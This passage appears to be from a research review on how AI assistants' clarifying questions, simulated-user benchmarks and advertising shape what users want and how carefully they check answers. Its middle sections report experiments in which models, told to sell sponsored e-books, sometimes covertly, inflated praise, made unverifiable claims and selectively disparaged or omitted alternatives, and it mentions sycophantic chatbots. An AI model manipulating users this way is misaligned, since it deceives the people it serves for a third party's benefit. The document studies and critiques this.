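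The last result depends on the high penalty for each question. Park and colleagues also used real data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, and counted each person's top two as liked. With the penalty set at 0.3 instead of 1, asking about four kinds gave the best average. As they put more weight on people who fared badly, the best number rose to nine, and then to all ten.

Guessing also makes results more alike. When the system asks nothing, it gives everyone the same thing. When it asks a little and aims for the best average, it infers each user's probable type and gives her that type's usual tastes, so there are only two possible results, however varied the users are. Park and colleagues show that caring more about fairness doesn't always bring more variety, because variety depends on how much the system asks, and that can fall again when the weight on the worst-off becomes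 very large.

A guess of this kind works like a default, except that the user may never learn there was an option. ChatGPT's shopping forms at least showed their preselected answers on the screen. If a travel assistant plans a weekend around museums because most visitors like them, the user may not know that it could have planned one around food. She can change the plan only if she notices this and thinks the change is worth the effort. If she accepts the plan, the records look the same as if she had wanted it.

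Park and colleagues' model assumes that the system knows how common each taste is. Real systems have to estimate this, and their data may come from earlier questions and guesses. In the leading-question example, such an estimate came out at 83% when the truth was 50%. With that estimate, the system in the model would have a reason to stop asking, since a large majority would seem to want the same thing. If it stopped, the error would be hard to discover, because users would no longer be giving answers that could contradict it.

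### Simulated users with fixed wishes

Testing these systems on people is slow and expensive, so developers often use simulated users instead. Usually a language model plays someone with a hidden intention that the researchers wrote in advance. The system asks questions, the simulated user answers, and the researchers score how well the system's result matches the hidden intention.

Li and colleagues tried this with GATE. Their simulated users included a junior surgeon who runs marathons, a follower of Kant's ethics, and someone with an exact pattern for valid email addresses. The simulations predicted which methods would work best with people for articles and email addresses, but not for the question about stealing bread. Li and colleagues suggest that one line about a moral theory can't capture how people reason about morality. Many people may also have had no settled view on stealing bread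 to simulate until the questions made them think about it.

A test in which users' intentions are fixed can't easily detect any effect that questions have on them. Suppose simulated users replace the 1,000 people in the leading-question example, and each answers truthfully from her hidden intention. The leading question and a neutral one would then both get the right answer every time. A developer comparing the two would see no difference, and might keep the leading question if it happened to be shorter. Training a model on such tests doesn't teach it to avoid leading questions. The same applies to mathematical models in which users know what they want and report it exactly, as in Park and colleagues' work, and to the simulated shoppers of Saracay and colleagues, whose target item never changes.

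Researchers could make the test detect response bias by having simulated users sometimes answer incorrectly. If half of those who wanted B said "A" to the leading question, as in the example, the score against hidden intentions would fall to 70%, compared with 80% for a neutral question that people answer correctly four times in five. But the researchers would have to get those error rates from split-ballot experiments on people, because a language model playing a user may be more or less suggestible than the person it simulates.

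Preference change is harder to include because the score depends on a fixed hidden intention. If the conversation can change what the simulated user wants, the researchers have to decide whether to score the result against her old preference or her new one. Using the new one rewards a system for persuading her, while using the old one penalises it for teaching her something useful. If she had no preference before the conversation, there is no old one to use.

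To get around this, researchers could stop scoring single conversations and instead run the same simulated beginner through several fair versions of an interview to see whether she ends up with different boots. If she does, the system's choice of wording is partly deciding the outcome, and the size of the difference measures how much. Finding out whether real beginners are as easily influenced would still take an experiment with people, including some the system never interviewed.

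## Clarifying questions that make users check less

Even when an assistant asks a neutral question, gets a true answer and acts on it, the user may be worse off if being asked makes her check the result less carefully. Zheng and colleagues tested whether this happens in their experiment with paired options, mentioned earlier.

### Two questions and a planted fault

The study recruited 180 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person worked through three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds for cycling, getting a smart lock, planning a night in New York, renting a flat in Chicago, buying a first car, and booking a dinner for six. A short brief set three firm requirements for each decision. The smart lock, for example, had to come with a keypad, be in place within a week, and let a neighbour in on eleven days to look after a cat.

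Each requirement was paired with a preference that the brief left open. Before making recommendations, the assistant asked half the participants about two of these preferences. One question was whether they would rather fit the lock themselves, and deal with it if the door stuck, or pay someone to do it. The other half got recommendations straight away, with the preferences set at random.

The researchers had prepared all the recommendations in advance, with one paragraph for each part of the decision. Everyone saw one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In the question group, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't asked about. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock herself might be told to do so, but with a mounting bracket that would arrive in two weeks, after the deadline. The brief stayed on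 the screen, so she could catch the fault by checking the answer against it.

Even so, the faults were hard to spot. In a trial run with 21 people, six found the broken requirement and only one found a factual error. The researchers dropped factual errors from the main study because people found them so rarely that the questions could hardly have lowered the rate.

After reading each answer, participants either said they would use it as it was or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant.

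| | No questions | Two questions | Is luck an unlikely explanation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the answer unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Accepted it when it was correct | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted it when it was faulty | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Named the fault in a faulty answer | 38% | 30% | No |

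The questions raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of faulty answers by 13. People were more likely to accept a correct answer than a faulty one, by 22 points without the questions and 24 points with them. So the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer, without making them worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones.

Some of the extra acceptance is harmless. People who hadn't been asked about their tastes often got an option they didn't want, and they asked for a different one after 19% of answers, compared with 11% in the question group. That eight-point difference could account for more than half of the 14-point gap in acceptance. A person can accept an answer because she didn't check it or because it suits her, and the acceptance rate doesn't separate the two.

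The drop in review time needs similar caution. A few very slow readers pull up the average for the group without questions, and the study's statistical model estimates a typical reduction of about a quarter. Timing also began only when the answer arrived, after people in the question group had already thought about two of the three choices. They may have done some of their thinking earlier instead of skipping it.

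The groups didn't differ reliably in their general trust in the assistant or in their ratings of how useful the answers were and how hard they were to evaluate. When the researchers explained the faults at the end, the question group said they had noticed 40% of them and the other group said 50%, a difference that could also be due to chance. With 90 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a modest effect.

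### Faults in the parts people had discussed

The clearest evidence that people checked less comes from comparing the two faults that each person in the question group saw.

| Faulty answers only | No questions | Fault in a part not asked about | Fault in a part asked about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Left the faulty paragraph as it was | 57% | 59% | 72% |
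| Named the fault in a request | 38% | 37% | 23% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions did worse than people who had answered none only when the fault was in a part they had discussed. When the fault was elsewhere, the two groups did about equally well. General carelessness in the question group can't explain this, because the same people saw both kinds of fault. Differences in difficulty can't explain it either, because each fault appeared equally often in discussed and undiscussed parts.

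The sample was small, with 90 faulty answers of each kind, so the difference between 37% and 23% comes to 12 answers. People spent about the same time on an answer wherever the fault was. The researchers didn't measure the time spent on each paragraph, so we don't know whether people skimmed the parts they had discussed or read them looking only for their own choice.

When people later said they had noticed the fault, they had still left the faulty paragraph alone 24% of the time. When they said they had only suspected a problem, they had left it alone 90% of the time, almost as often as people who had noticed nothing.

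### Why this is not a leading question

A leading question affects the answer a person gives, but here the paired options were balanced and neither affected the firm requirements. The assistant did what the person chose. If someone asked her again a week later in neutral words, she would probably give the same answer, so the test for response bias and preference change would detect neither.

A clarifying question about one preference can make a user less likely to get something else she wanted. Suppose the assistant asks the boot buyer whether she would like brown or grey boots. She says brown, and it recommends a brown pair that arrives in September, after her trip. The boots match her real taste in colour, but she may be less likely to notice the delivery date than if the assistant had never asked about the boots. A split-ballot experiment comparing two wordings of the colour question would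 miss this because both wordings would have the same effect. The comparison has to include people who weren't asked a question.

This can happen unintentionally, but a seller could exploit it by asking about a feature and putting an unfavourable term next to the buyer's choice. The next section covers a related problem, whether shoppers notice paid promotion.

### Feeling understood

Zheng and colleagues suggest that people check less because they feel understood. They draw on Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's 1991 theory of grounding. In that theory, people in conversation ask, answer and acknowledge until each thinks the other has understood well enough to go on. When an assistant asks about installation and then repeats the user's choice in its recommendation, the user may assume installation is settled and stop thinking about the deadline.

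The ratings at the end fit this. On a seven-point scale, people in the question group gave the assistant 5.4 for understanding what mattered to them, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They also felt less need to double-check its answers (5.1 versus 5.7). But people gave these ratings after making all their decisions, so they may have concluded that the assistant understood them because they had accepted its answers. The researchers compared the groups' averages and didn't report whether the people who felt best understood were the ones who checked least.

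In the question group, 81% also agreed that being asked questions had made them trust the final answer more. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey asked whether they agreed with that claim, which encourages people to say yes, and the groups' trust ratings didn't reliably differ.

Other research supports parts of the explanation. For *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, Tix (2024) built a program that asked people questions before writing a short document for them. After answering the questions but before seeing any document, one participant wrote, "It makes me feel confident that the AI will write a better letter". About 65% of users said the AI seemed more engaged with their problem because it had asked. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a review, describes a voice search study in which clarification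 improved people's experience even where it didn't improve the system's performance. So people can like being asked regardless of what the system does with their answers.

A friendly manner can also affect decisions. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded whether they did. Participants with a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with a neutral one. Whether people checked depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as their trust in chatbots. A warm tone isn't the same as showing understanding, but neither is evidence that an answer is right.

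The feeling of being understood may also grow with use. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people felt slightly better understood by their chatbot over three weeks, and the increase was steeper with a chatbot designed to be sycophantic. If feeling understood reduces checking, a session of about 17 minutes like Zheng and colleagues' may understate the effect on regular users. Or it may overstate the effect, because regular users have more chances to notice the assistant's mistakes.

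### Being asked or getting what one asked for

People who answered questions also got recommendations that matched their answers, while people who answered none got random ones. The faulty paragraph always followed the person's own choice if it was in a part the assistant had asked about, and a random choice if it wasn't. So people may have checked less because the assistant had asked them questions, or because the paragraph gave them what they wanted. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these causes, and they suspect both contributed.

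A recommendation that matches what the user wanted is plausibly enough to make them check less. For example, someone who sees the brown boots she had in mind has less reason to read on. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

Some older research on travel recommendations suggests that asking questions also affects how people perceive a recommendation. In an experiment with 401 people choosing a spring break destination, Gretzel (2004), in *Consumer Responses to Preference Elicitation Processes in Destination Recommendation Systems*, found that the content of the questions mattered little, while the form in which people answered mattered more. Gretzel and Fesenmaier (2005), in *Persuasiveness of preference elicitation processes in destination recommendation systems*, reported that people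 took relevant, transparent questions and the length of the questioning as signs of personal service, which made the recommendation seem to suit them better. Neither study measured whether people checked the recommendation.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested a kind of personalisation in which the assistant asked no extra questions. Their 407 participants decided whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts, and for some participants it explained its points in terms of their job, studies or hobbies. Most people who had approved the budget changed their minds whichever version they saw, and the tailored explanations didn't detectably change how many did. This counts against the idea that any personalisation makes people rely on an assistant.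 But using cooking terms to explain something to a keen cook is quite different from recommending what she wants.

An experiment could separate the two causes by surveying everyone about their tastes some weeks earlier. Later, the assistant would ask half of them again and ask the others nothing. Within each half, some people would get recommendations that matched their tastes and others would get random ones. If people who weren't asked again missed more faults in matching recommendations than in random ones, the match would be responsible. If people who were asked again missed more faults than those who weren't, even in random recommendations, the asking would be responsible. Some of them would probably read more closely, though, because they were annoyed that the assistant had ignored their answers.

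### Better answers and less checking

Most studies of clarifying questions report that people like them or that they improve the result. Tix's 65 participants requested 71 documents, and the program wrote two versions of each, one using the person's answers and one using only the original request. People preferred the version that used their answers in 41 cases and the other in 25, without being told which was which. Participants could then ask for revisions, and the 36 who did preferred the version that used their answers by 18 to 13, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions gave people a better first draft, but some people could get about as far by asking for changes afterwards.

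Sayres and colleagues had 130 people take their own health questions to both an ordinary version of Google's Gemini and the "Wayfinding AI", which asked them for details. People found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, though they had no clear preference about which to use next time. The researchers measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether the answers were correct.

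People can also be pleased with a system's questions when their answers give it wrong information. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), users searched for a given product by answering an average of 11 to 21 questions. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful, although 12% to 17% of answers contradicted the product's description.

These results are compatible with less checking, because questions can improve what the assistant produces and still lead users to do less to correct it. Tix's participants compared two documents side by side, which probably made them read both. Most users get one answer and have to decide whether to check it more closely.

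Whether the user benefits overall depends on how many faults the questions prevent. If 20 answers in every 100 break a requirement, people who behave like Zheng's participants will accept about 8 of those without questions and about 10 with them. The questions would have to reduce the faulty answers from 20 to 15 just to offset that increase. Asking whether someone wants brown or grey boots can't do that, because the AI still won't know when she needs them, but asking for the date of her trip might. The calculation leaves out the benefit of getting the right colour, which may matter more to her than a small risk of a late delivery.

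The rates would be different outside the experiment. The participants earned £3, plus 20 pence for finishing and passing the attention checks, and none of them had to live with the lock or the flat. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that people rely less on wrong AI answers when checking is more worthwhile, so a person spending her own money may be more careful. She also knows her own deadline rather than learning it from a brief. On the other hand, the participants were told to compare each answer with a list of requirements that stayed in front of them, and two out of three answers were wrong. A shopper usually has no such list and sees fewer mistakes, so she has less reason to look for them.

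## Shopping assistants that teach and shopping assistants that sell

If people check recommendations less after answering an assistant's questions, it matters more whose interests the assistant serves. Saracay and colleagues (2026) measured how well shopping assistants teach shoppers which features to have a view on. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how well assistants sell products the researchers had marked as sponsored.

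### Features a buyer cannot describe yet

Saracay and colleagues argue that most assistants treat the user as an expert who already knows what she wants and only needs to be asked. In their model, CoPref, they name the three kinds of product feature mentioned at the beginning.

| Kind of feature | What she needs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | A question | Price, size |
| Experience | Examples to look at | Neckline of a sweater |
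| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

The names come from economics, where an experience feature is one buyers can judge only by using the product. CoPref's definition is looser and fits a neckline better than the comfort of a boot. The same feature can also fall into different categories for different people. An experienced hiker can say she wants deep lugs, while a beginner first has to learn what lugs do.

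In the model, the user starts with a few preferences and gains another when the assistant brings up a feature in a suitable way. A question can add only search features. An example can add search or experience features, and an explanation can add search or credence features. The user then picks a product using only the preferences she has by then. Suppose the best boots for her are wide, unlined and under $150, but she has thought only about price. If the assistant offers five pairs under $150 and never mentions width or lining, she has a one in five chance of picking the right pair.

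To check the model against real people, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants to imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation.

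These percentages are best read as upper limits. The researchers counted any typed answer as a preference formed, but people may answer without having a preference. In Bishop's Cincinnati survey, about a third gave an opinion on a law that didn't exist. The study had no comparison group that answered again without help, and the researchers didn't check whether the preferences lasted. The participants were recruited by word of mouth and were mostly young.

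### Testing how much assistants teach

CoShop, the benchmark built on this model, has 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each is based on a real customer, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The assistant can talk to the shopper for up to five turns. It then searches a catalogue of tens of thousands of items and recommends five. A language model playing the shopper picks one of the five based only on the preferences the shopper has gained, and the assistant succeeds if that item is the target.

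Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it had the full list of preferences from the start and 27.6% when it had to draw them out in conversation. None of the five models tested scored above 56% on any kind of product. GPT-5.2 scored 56% on clothes but only 6% on books. It averaged 57.0% when shoppers could state any preference on request and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations.

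The models' instructions included a summary of the three kinds of feature, but none volunteered technical explanations. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly, and it stopped after two turns in 37% of conversations. GPT-4.1 mini, an older, smaller model that usually talked for all five turns, did better on average, at 36%. Its score rose to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of items with complete ones. Newer models have since been released, so the scores may understate what current assistants can do.

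A good score shows that an assistant taught the shopper something. But because the target fixes her preferences, the test can't detect an assistant that steers them. If the target is a pair of unlined boots, she will still want unlined boots after the assistant calls them a beginner's mistake. A slanted final report can lower the score, since she chooses from it and may pick the wrong item, but forgetting to mention something can lower the score by the same amount, so the score doesn't distinguish slant from oversight.

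### Selling e-books

Salvi and colleagues tested steering directly, with people instead of simulated shoppers. Their 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles averaging $7.40. The software randomly selected a fifth of the displayed books to mark as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

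One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. People in the other four groups each talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one of these groups, the sponsored books came first but kept their usual catalogue descriptions. In the other three, the model had instructions to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. One of these three groups also got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, and in another the model had to hide what it was doing.

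| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detected the promotion | Change in keeping the book after learning the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

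The researchers measured detection by asking people whether the session had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the named books that were sponsored, with people who noticed no bias scored as zero. With open persuasion, only 22.3% reported any bias, though most of them could name the sponsored books.

Listing sponsored books first did little to make people choose them, which fits the small order effects in surveys. Moving from a search page to a chat window made no reliable difference either. Instructing the models to persuade had by far the largest effect, and it worked about as well with all five. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but people still chose sponsored books far more often than when the books were only listed first.

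The models praised nearly every sponsored book in stronger terms than its catalogue entry justified. They linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often than other books. For sponsored books, they were also 43 points more likely to make claims about reviews or cultural importance that the catalogue couldn't confirm. Provably false claims were rare.

The models also played down the alternatives. They were 55 points more likely to attach warnings or caveats to an unsponsored book than to a sponsored one, and 42 points more likely to describe it flatly. When a model used caveats only on the unsponsored books, the reader was about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored one than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation,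 so these links may partly reflect which readers were easier to persuade.

### Whether people wanted the books

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced people, reasoning that those who had merely gone along with the assistant would have taken the dollar.

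That conclusion seems too strong. The software picked sponsored books at random from titles that matched the reader's request, so a sponsored book on average matched as well as any other. A reader who didn't much mind which book she got could follow the assistant's advice and be just as content. The keeping rate would then be the same in every group, whether the assistant had convinced people or only influenced a choice they cared little about. Most people also gave up a book worth several dollars for one dollar, so their conviction can't have been very strong.

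The researchers then told participants about the experiment, including which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. The share of the persuaded group who kept their book fell by a net 5.2 points, from about 38%. That means about one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up, compared with about one in thirty on the search page. The persuaded group also includes people who hadn't chosen a sponsored book and so had less reason to reconsider.

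Still, most people who had kept a sponsored book presumably went on keeping it. This could mean that they had formed a preference for it, since their decision determined their payment and they didn't change their minds after learning about the sponsorship. But they decided again only minutes later. People tend to like what they have just chosen and may not want to admit that they were fooled, so the design can't show whether they preferred the book or were defending their earlier choice.

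As in the writing experiments, people learned about the bias but not what the assistant had left out. They could exchange their book only for a dollar, so someone who suspected another book would have suited her better could not switch to it. A stronger test would have people choose again a week later from the same books, shown in random order with plain catalogue descriptions. If about 60% of the persuaded group still picked a sponsored book, the model had probably changed what they wanted, but if only around 20% did, it had mostly influenced that one choice.

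Many readers probably had no preference among books they had never heard of. On the constructed view of preferences, the assistant helped create one, and whether that helped the reader depends on the reasons it gave. A reader can use the fact that a thriller is set in her home town. But if a model with no reviews to consult tells her that critics adored it, her preference is based on the model's guess. Participants couldn't check such claims because the researchers had asked them not to look up the books.

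### What teaching and selling have in common

CoShop rewards assistants for naming features, showing examples and explaining technical points, but an assistant trying to sell something does these things too. A beginner who is told "These boots have deep lugs, which grip well in mud" learns something about boots and becomes more likely to buy that pair. The sentence is true whether or not the maker has paid for it. To judge whether the assistant is teaching or selling, she would need to know what it left out, such as that deep lugs wear down faster on pavements, and whether it would have told her as much about the other pairs.

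The same is true of omissions. In CoShop, assistants often left out product features, which Saracay and colleagues treat as poor communication. In the book experiment, the models deliberately left out features of the unsponsored books, and this was one of the tactics most closely linked to success. A shopper in a single conversation can't tell whether an omission is poor communication or a sales tactic.

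Researchers can tell whether a shopping assistant is teaching or selling by comparing how it treats each product across many conversations. In the persuasion group, descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books. When sponsored books only came first, the assistant described them in almost the same language as the others.

Shoppers can also ask an assistant to treat products equally. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that adding about thirty tokens (some twenty words) to the user's request removed the effect of sponsorship, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Judging by the title, this might work because a table gives every product the same columns. But the tests measured models' recommendations, not people's purchases, and shoppers have to suspect a problem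 before they think to ask.

A table also doesn't show who chose its columns. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes promotion that names no product, so the reply contains no sponsored product to label. A dominant treadmill manufacturer could pay for an assistant to suggest buying "a good treadmill", or supplement makers could pay for it to suggest to a tired user that they may have a vitamin deficiency.

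A question could serve the same purpose. Suppose a company that makes waterproof linings pays an assistant to ask every boot buyer how wet her walks will be. The wording is neutral, the assistant describes every boot fairly, and the question may be useful to her. But the question makes waterproofing a criterion for buyers who would otherwise have thought about weight or width. As with the question about boot colour, comparing two wordings of it would not reveal the effect.

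Neither study tests this kind of steering. CoShop can't detect it, and in the book experiment the software chose the sponsored titles at random from each search, so the model couldn't aim its questions at them before the first search. The 61.2% therefore mostly measures how well models pitch a book once they know what the reader likes. The effect of a paid question could be larger or smaller.

### Labels and explanations

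The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample is too small to rule out a reduction of up to about 12 points, but even then nearly half of people would have picked a sponsored book. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the group without labels, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

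Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't apply them to the assistant's advice. A label shows that a book is sponsored, but not that the lukewarm description of the book beside it is part of the promotion. The labels also barely changed how the models sold the books, and sometimes a model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The 35.1% detection rate is the share of people who said the session had seemed biased, so the other two thirds may include people who saw the labels but thought the advice was fair. Their choices may not have been mistakes either, because a sponsored book can be the one a reader would enjoy most. In the writing experiments, warnings about a slanted assistant also didn't reduce its influence.

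Explaining the recommendation would tell users more than a label, but it is hard to do well. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, tested a laptop adviser that leaves less room for persuasion. A separate program ranks the laptops by fixed rules, and the language model can describe them using only information from the catalogue. A button marked "Why this ranking?" shows how well each laptop matches the user's requirements and how many points it lost on each feature.

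Only seven people tried it, enough to find problems but not to say how common they are. Several liked the idea of the explanation, but it caused the most serious problem in the study. One person couldn't see why a laptop had a 34% price penalty, and was also confused that a laptop had lost points for storage, which nobody had asked about. The system had inferred that requirement, much as the assistant in the opening example added wet mountain trails to the boot buyer's wishes. But without the explanation, nobody would have noticed the inference.

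Two of the seven worried that a commercial version might steer them towards more expensive laptops. Another liked that the assistant had no apparent "agenda or narrative". The detection rates in the book experiment show that people can easily get that impression from an assistant that does have an agenda.

### Steering without instructions

Salvi and colleagues told their models to persuade. There is little evidence on whether ordinary models push people towards particular products without being told to.

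In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and users who wanted advice or information. They instructed some of the models to be persuasive. Of the 7,657 replies analysed from models without such instructions, all but three used at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments by humans on the same subjects.

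These numbers are less alarming than they sound. The most common technique, in 68.9% of replies, was "logical appeal", so an answer that gives reasons counts as persuasion. Popular Reddit comments are probably shorter than a model's replies, which leaves less room for any technique, and none of the four Reddit forums was about shopping. A language model did the counting, the users were simulated, and nobody measured what anyone chose. The study shows that models give arguments for what they say, but not that they favour any product.

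The preference for a brand might come from the training data, in which case there would be no sponsor to disclose. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), which studies manipulative patterns in models' replies, lists "brand favoritism" as one and gives biased training data and commercial interests as possible causes. Including it in the list doesn't show how often models do this. Ordinary models do influence what people write in consistent directions, as when Indian writers drifted towards Western examples, so a lean towards well-known brands would not be surprising.

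### Advertising in assistants by late 2026

The commercial reasons to steer users have grown quickly. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The company aims for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

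In October, OpenAI extended its ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries, for a total of 89. More than 100,000 advertisers have used them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Only people on the Free and Go plans see ads. Salvi and colleagues note that Google also puts ads in its AI search summaries.

The ads that OpenAI announced in January appear below ChatGPT's answer, with a label. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the ads don't change the answers. If that is right, they are more like the placement groups in the book experiment, where promotion had little effect, than the persuasion groups.

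Newer formats are closer to persuasion. In September, OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which the company says people can talk to after clicking an ad (Schwartz, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, 2026). It has since added a free version for American online businesses (Digiday, *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*). OpenAI builds each agent from the business's instructions and product list. The agent talks shoppers through size, colour and price, and can suggest related purchases. OpenAI says it plans "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries*, 2026).

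With these agents, the seller influences the questions as well as the recommendation. If a boot maker's agent asks a buyer what colour she would like, she may reasonably treat it as she would a salesperson in the maker's own shop. The agent has its own label and a separate chat, so she has a better chance of being wary of its advice than the readers whose supposedly general assistant was promoting particular books. But she comes from a conversation with ChatGPT, which she may consider neutral, and the agent looks and talks much like it.

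Nobody outside the companies seems to have measured how much these agents change what people buy. An OpenAI executive told Digiday that early tests were promising, mainly because of how deeply people engaged. Smartly, an advertising technology firm, says that a similar format on Meta's platforms sells five times as much as basic ads, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT*. But Smartly is reporting on its own product, and people who choose to chat with a shop may already be more likely to buy.

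Independent checks of businesses' agents would be difficult because the businesses see only the themes of the conversations, while OpenAI keeps the transcripts. OpenAI's promise about ordinary answers is easier to test. Researchers could send the same buying requests many times from Free and Plus accounts that use the same model, and compare which brands, features and price ranges come up. This would show a difference between the plans, but not a bias towards advertisers that is the same in both.

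## Standards and rules for fair asking

Most people would agree that it was wrong if ChatGPT favoured its advertisers' products. Most of the influence described so far is harder to judge, because every question influences people a little and some of that influence is helpful. Researchers have proposed three standards for telling help from steering. The boot buyer, who clicked the "fully waterproof" option with the "recommended" badge, is a good test of these standards because her case is so ordinary.

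### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran think AI systems will inevitably change what people want, so they propose limiting the change instead of preventing it. In their model, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and five constraints restrict how it may do so.

The model separates what a system does from how it presents options and asks for input. In the boot exchange, the search belongs to the first part, and the question, menu and badge belong to the second. This separation should show whether an effect comes from the algorithm or from designers' choices. The distinction blurs when the AI writes the questions and options itself, as Claude does with its question tool.

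The inner coherence constraint concerns conflict between a person's passing wants, practical goals, identity and values. The buyer wants to finish quickly but also wants comfortable feet in August. An assistant that hurries her into the first answer serves her wish to finish quickly at the expense of her comfort.

Epistemic integrity requires that the factual errors behind a preference don't grow. The assistant breaks this rule if the badge makes her believe that all experienced hikers wear waterproof boots. Omissions are harder to catch. If the assistant tells her that linings keep rain out but never mentions sweat, she has learned something true, and it is hard to name a belief of hers that became less accurate, unless her general idea of which boots would suit her counts.

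Under the standard of reflective endorsement, asking is fair if the user would not regret the result when she looks back. Kanwal and Tran judge this by her final preferences, so an assistant that persuades her completely will meet the standard.

That gap is one reason for the next constraint, bounded influence, which caps the distance between her preferences and a baseline, meaning what she would have wanted under some other arrangement. If she had a 40% chance of wanting waterproof boots without the badge and 60% with it, the distance is 20 points, so a cap of 10 would rule out the badge. But the formula compares averages, so it can miss some influence. Suppose she starts with a 50% chance of wanting the boots, and the assistant picks a side at random and talks her into it. Her average chance is still 50%, so the measured influence is zero, even though the assistant's random choice decided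 what she wanted.

The last constraint, empowerment, is the easiest to apply. When a system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep her options open. After she clicks one badged answer, the assistant should probably show her some unlined boots too.

The weak point is the baseline. Compared with buying alone, where the buyer would never have thought about width, an assistant that mentions it has influenced her and used up some of its allowance. Compared with a good salesperson, who would have mentioned width, an assistant departs from the baseline by keeping quiet. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary with the setting and suggest a human tutor for education. They leave open both the choice of baseline and the size of each cap, and say that their constraints are "not uniquely correct". A boot seller and a consumer group could therefore both adopt the framework and disagree about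 the badge, though they would at least have to say which baseline they were using.

Kanwal and Tran also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a system with small and passing effects may not need to meet them. Influence on one boot purchase seems small enough, but the effects of an assistant that asks millions of buyers the same question may not be.

### The earlier self and the later self

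Most methods for training AI systems avoid these problems by assuming that people's preferences stay the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when preferences change. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. When she later asks it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger, the assistant has to choose which request to follow.

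The usual mathematical model of such a system is a Markov decision process. At each step the system acts, the situation changes, and a fixed formula scores the result. Carroll and colleagues let the formula depend on the person's state of mind, including her beliefs and moods, and let the system's actions change that state.

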